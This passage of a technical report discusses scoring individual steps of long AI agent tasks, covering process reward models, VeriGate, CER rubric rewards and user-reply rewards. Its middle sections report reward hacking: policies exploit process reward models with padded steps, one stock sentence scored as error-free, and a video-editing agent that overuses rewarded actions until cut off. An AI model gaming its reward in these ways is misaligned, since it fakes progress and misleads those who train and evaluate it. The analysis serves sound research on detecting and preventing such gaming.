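Updating an active verifier also requires new attempts with reliable verdicts. Wang, Lu and colleagues could retrain their judge on the stronger policy's attempts because OSWorld has a checking script for every task. Most applications have no such scripts, so developers would need people to inspect the results. Those people would also have to check the hidden settings and files that made an active verifier necessary.

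## Scoring the steps of long tasks

Even an active verifier usually returns only one verdict after the agent has finished, which doesn't show which actions contributed to the result. Useful actions still become more likely in the long run, because they occur more often in successes than in failures. But when each attempt contains hundreds of actions, that difference becomes clear only after a great many attempts.

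Learning is slower still when successes are rare, because more groups contain only failures. If each attempt earns a reward with probability p, all G attempts in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time therefore learns nothing from about 66% of its groups of eight. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. After one pass of training, the share was still 39.9%.

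A single score for the whole task can also rate unequal failures the same. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both get zero. One reproduces a bug and finds the faulty module but doesn't finish, while the other browses unrelated files. Scoring each step would let the policy learn from what the first agent did well.

### One wrong invoice

Suppose an agent has to email a customer the March invoice but opens the May one. To score each step, developers let the agent finish the task from that point, say, ten times and count the successes.

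| Step | Right in itself? | Continuations that succeed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 30% | |
| Opens the invoice folder | yes | 40% | +10 |
| Sorts the files by date | yes | 60% | +20 |
| Opens the May invoice | no | 10% | −50 |
| Exports it as a PDF | yes | 10% | 0 |
| Enters the customer's address | yes | 10% | 0 |
| Attaches the PDF and sends the email | yes | 0% | −10 |

If one of the other seven attempts in the group succeeds, GRPO gives all six steps here an advantage of −0.38. In the last column, the third step instead gets most of the blame, and the two steps before it get credit.

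The two kinds of step score differ on the last step, sending the email. The step looks right in itself, but it removes the chance to correct the earlier mistake. Until the email was sent, one continuation in ten noticed the wrong month and went back.

The two scoring methods also create different incentives. The changes in the chance of success add up to −30 percentage points, which is the final result minus the chance at the start, so extra steps can't raise the total. With one point for every correct step, this failed attempt would score five out of six, and the policy could earn more by adding harmless steps.

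### Where step scores come from

People can label steps by hand, but the work is slow and they make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels for mathematics.

Sampling continuations requires a verifier for the final result but no step labels. However, the invoice example takes 60 continuations, and an attempt with two hundred actions would take 2,000, each starting from an exact copy of the application as it was at that step. Yao and colleagues consider this impractical for long agent tasks. Ten continuations per step also give only a rough estimate, since a single success is the difference between 30% and 40%. The scores depend on the policy as well, because a better policy would notice the wrong month more often.

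Milestones are intermediate states that a program can check, such as whether the March invoice is open. Checking them takes little compute, but somebody has to define them for each task, and they can penalise a good shortcut. For example, an agent that forwards an old email with the right invoice attached would miss this milestone because it never opens the invoice folder.

A *process reward model* is trained to predict step scores, usually from human labels or sampled continuations. Developers often combine its scores into one reward for the whole attempt, and the result depends on how they combine them. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the reward is 0.8 if they use the last score, 0.2 if they use the lowest and 0.13 if they multiply all four.

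Step scores alone can't teach an agent to take an action it never tries. Sahu and Pandey gave their computer-use agent a score of 1 for a step that made progress and 0 for continuing after the task was complete. The agent never tried to stop at that point, so they had to train it on the correct action directly.

### Training against a process reward model

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with several rewards. One run used a rule that checked the final answer, and another used the product of the step scores from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Two other runs used step scores only when every attempt in a group had a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

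| Reward | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH-500 | AMC (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Final answer, or product if all fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| Final answer, or separate step scores if all fail (VeriGate) | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Gupta and Joshi report the GSM8K result as a fall from 71.11% to 31.16%, but these are the final scores of two separate runs. The difference also depended on the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 92.33% and 92.00%.

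On hard problems, the small policy's process reward rose quickly while its share of correct answers hardly changed. The process reward model used in training gave the policy's solutions an average score of 0.51, but a second one, Math-Shepherd, gave them only 0.03. The policy had apparently learned to write solutions that one particular model scores highly.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the same size on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. Training also raised the average score of the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording those solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, erasing 43% of the gain.

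Accuracy stayed near zero, so most of the other 57% of the gain was probably also undeserved, rather than the result of better reasoning. That reward depended on something that rewording did not change.

When trained with a different process reward model, from Qwen, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This model scores steps by whether they contain errors, and that sentence contains none, so the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. Two earlier tests had not predicted this failure. The Qwen model had resisted an attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would raise its score, and rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed either model's scores.

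AIME problems are extremely hard for such a small policy, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run with a correct reward, so the experiment shows that both models can be exploited but not how much a perfect verifier would have helped.

*Stop Summation* (2025) records other tricks, including solutions that contain only planning, solutions written as one very long step, and replies such as "Thank you." The one-step solutions appeared because the study's advantage calculation penalised answers with more steps.

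These three studies concern reasoning tasks, where the policy writes a solution and receives no feedback from an environment, so they don't show how often agents would exploit step scores. But an agent can pad its work with actions as well as text, and this has happened in at least one case.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on both outcome and process rewards. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent seems to have overused the behaviour that earned process rewards until it ran out of turns. It was cut off in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when it trained on outcome rewards alone.

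### Keeping the final result in charge

The video-editing study solved this by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone. On the fourth, called Fine Cut, training improved the score by 0.141 instead of 0.050. Step scores therefore helped this agent early on, but mainly on one type of task.

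VeriGate controls step scores differently. If a group of attempts includes both correct and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, so a step gets credit for the work it leads to. It then compares these sums across the group.

This comparison cancels any change that raises or rescales all the sums in a group equally. But if the scores are positive, a policy might still gain by padding a single attempt, because extra steps increase the sums for all the steps before them.

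Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the larger one across six benchmarks. In percentage points, the average gains are only about 3.0 and 1.6. The table above suggests that most of the protection comes from the rule about when to use step scores. With that rule, even the product, which did so much damage alone, was harmless on GSM8K and raised the AMC score.

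The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists other combinations, including one for code generation that rewards reasoning only when the program succeeds. This avoids rewarding persuasive reasoning that produces a failed program, but the model can't learn from a group of attempts in which every program fails.

### Predicting the result before the end

Yao and colleagues score an unfinished attempt by how likely it is to succeed, instead of judging each action. The ideal score is the probability that the current policy will go on to pass the tests. For training, only the differences between scores within a group need to be correct.

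Contextual Early Reward (CER) stops each training attempt after 40 turns. A judge then scores the attempt against a rubric for that task, with criteria such as whether the agent has found the relevant code. No tests run during training, but the rubrics depend on earlier test results. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria by comparing earlier attempts that had passed or failed the tests, and CER's developers adjusted the criteria's weights to match those results.

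Qwen 3.5 9B was trained on three splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 training tasks. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved.

| Reward | Part of the attempt trained on | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 44.5% |
| Final tests | all of it | 49.7% |
| Final tests | first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| CER | first 40 turns | 51.6% |

Training on only the first 40 turns made no difference by itself, so CER's small lead presumably comes from its reward. The lead may also be due to chance, because the published intervals of about one point either way cover variation in testing but not variation between training runs, which Sahu and Pandey found can be very large.

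The saving in computation is clearer. At the same number of training steps, CER used 52.7% fewer tokens, not counting the work of building the rubrics. It discarded 9.9% of groups for lack of a useful difference, compared with 34.3% under the final tests.

During training, the rubric and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy can still learn from a signal this weak if the signal's errors don't consistently favour one kind of bad work. Final tests measured the improvement, so the policy had learned more than how to score well with the judge.

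Yao and colleagues also used early scores to choose among eight attempts, without training the policy. They compared CER with learned critics, models trained to predict success from past trajectories. The table shows how often the chosen attempt solved the task, using each method's best setting.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| OpenHands Critic | 60.4% | 64.6% |
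| SWE-RM (sees the finished attempt) | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| CER | 67.6% | 71.4% |

They conclude that learned critics can be sensitive to changes in the policy or the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. SWE-RM learned mainly from another Qwen model, and it trails CER by more on Nemotron (6.0 points) than on Qwen (3.8).

However, SWE-RM beats random choice by about three points on both models, so the gap between CER and SWE-RM is wider on Nemotron because CER does better there. OpenHands Critic's weak results fit the explanation better, but confirming it would require testing the critic on the kind of agent it was trained on, then changing the policy and the scaffold separately.

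CER's written advice doesn't always carry over from one model to another either. In a test on a sample of 100 tasks, its judge used notes on past mistakes in judging attempts. Notes based on Qwen's attempts improved Nemotron's results by one or two points, but notes based on Nemotron's attempts lowered Qwen's results by five to seven.

### User replies as a signal

Users of coding agents often comment several times before a task is done. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used these comments as a reward for parts of a long session. The team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers at its own company. Each trajectory has about four rounds, where a round is a user's message and the agent's full response.

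Qwen-Plus, acting as a judge, labelled each user reply by what it implied about the response before it. Of the replies, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users rarely praise good work and usually move on to the next request. More than half of the complaints were about mistakes in carrying out the task, and about a fifth were about misunderstandings.

The team trained on this fixed record with Span-KTO, a form of preference training that makes responses users approved more likely than they were under the starting model and rejected ones less likely. The model learns to imitate responses that drew a neutral reply.

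On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark of software tasks, the resulting model solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate all the responses equally. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 59.8% and 54.2%. These figures compare two ways of training and don't show how much either one improved the original model. The team chose the best checkpoint for each.

Simply leaving out the rejected responses lowered average performance on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a rejected response, like the failed invoice attempt, can still contain many good steps. The label applies to everything the agent did between two messages, so it doesn't distinguish those steps from the mistake.

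The engineers could recognise bad code and explain what was wrong with it. Customers without engineering training might approve a program that only appears to work, and engineers elsewhere might object to different things. The judge also misinterprets some replies, particularly those that only hint at dissatisfaction.

A user can also complain unfairly, for example when the agent followed an instruction that the user later regretted. The judge separately recorded whether each complaint was fair, but the published training formula uses only the positive, neutral or negative label. Unless the team removed unfair complaints beforehand, the model learned to avoid responses that had done what the user asked.

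Missing feedback is harder to correct. If the user doesn't notice a bug until the following week, their next message is probably a new request. The judge then labels it neutral, and the model learns to imitate the faulty code.
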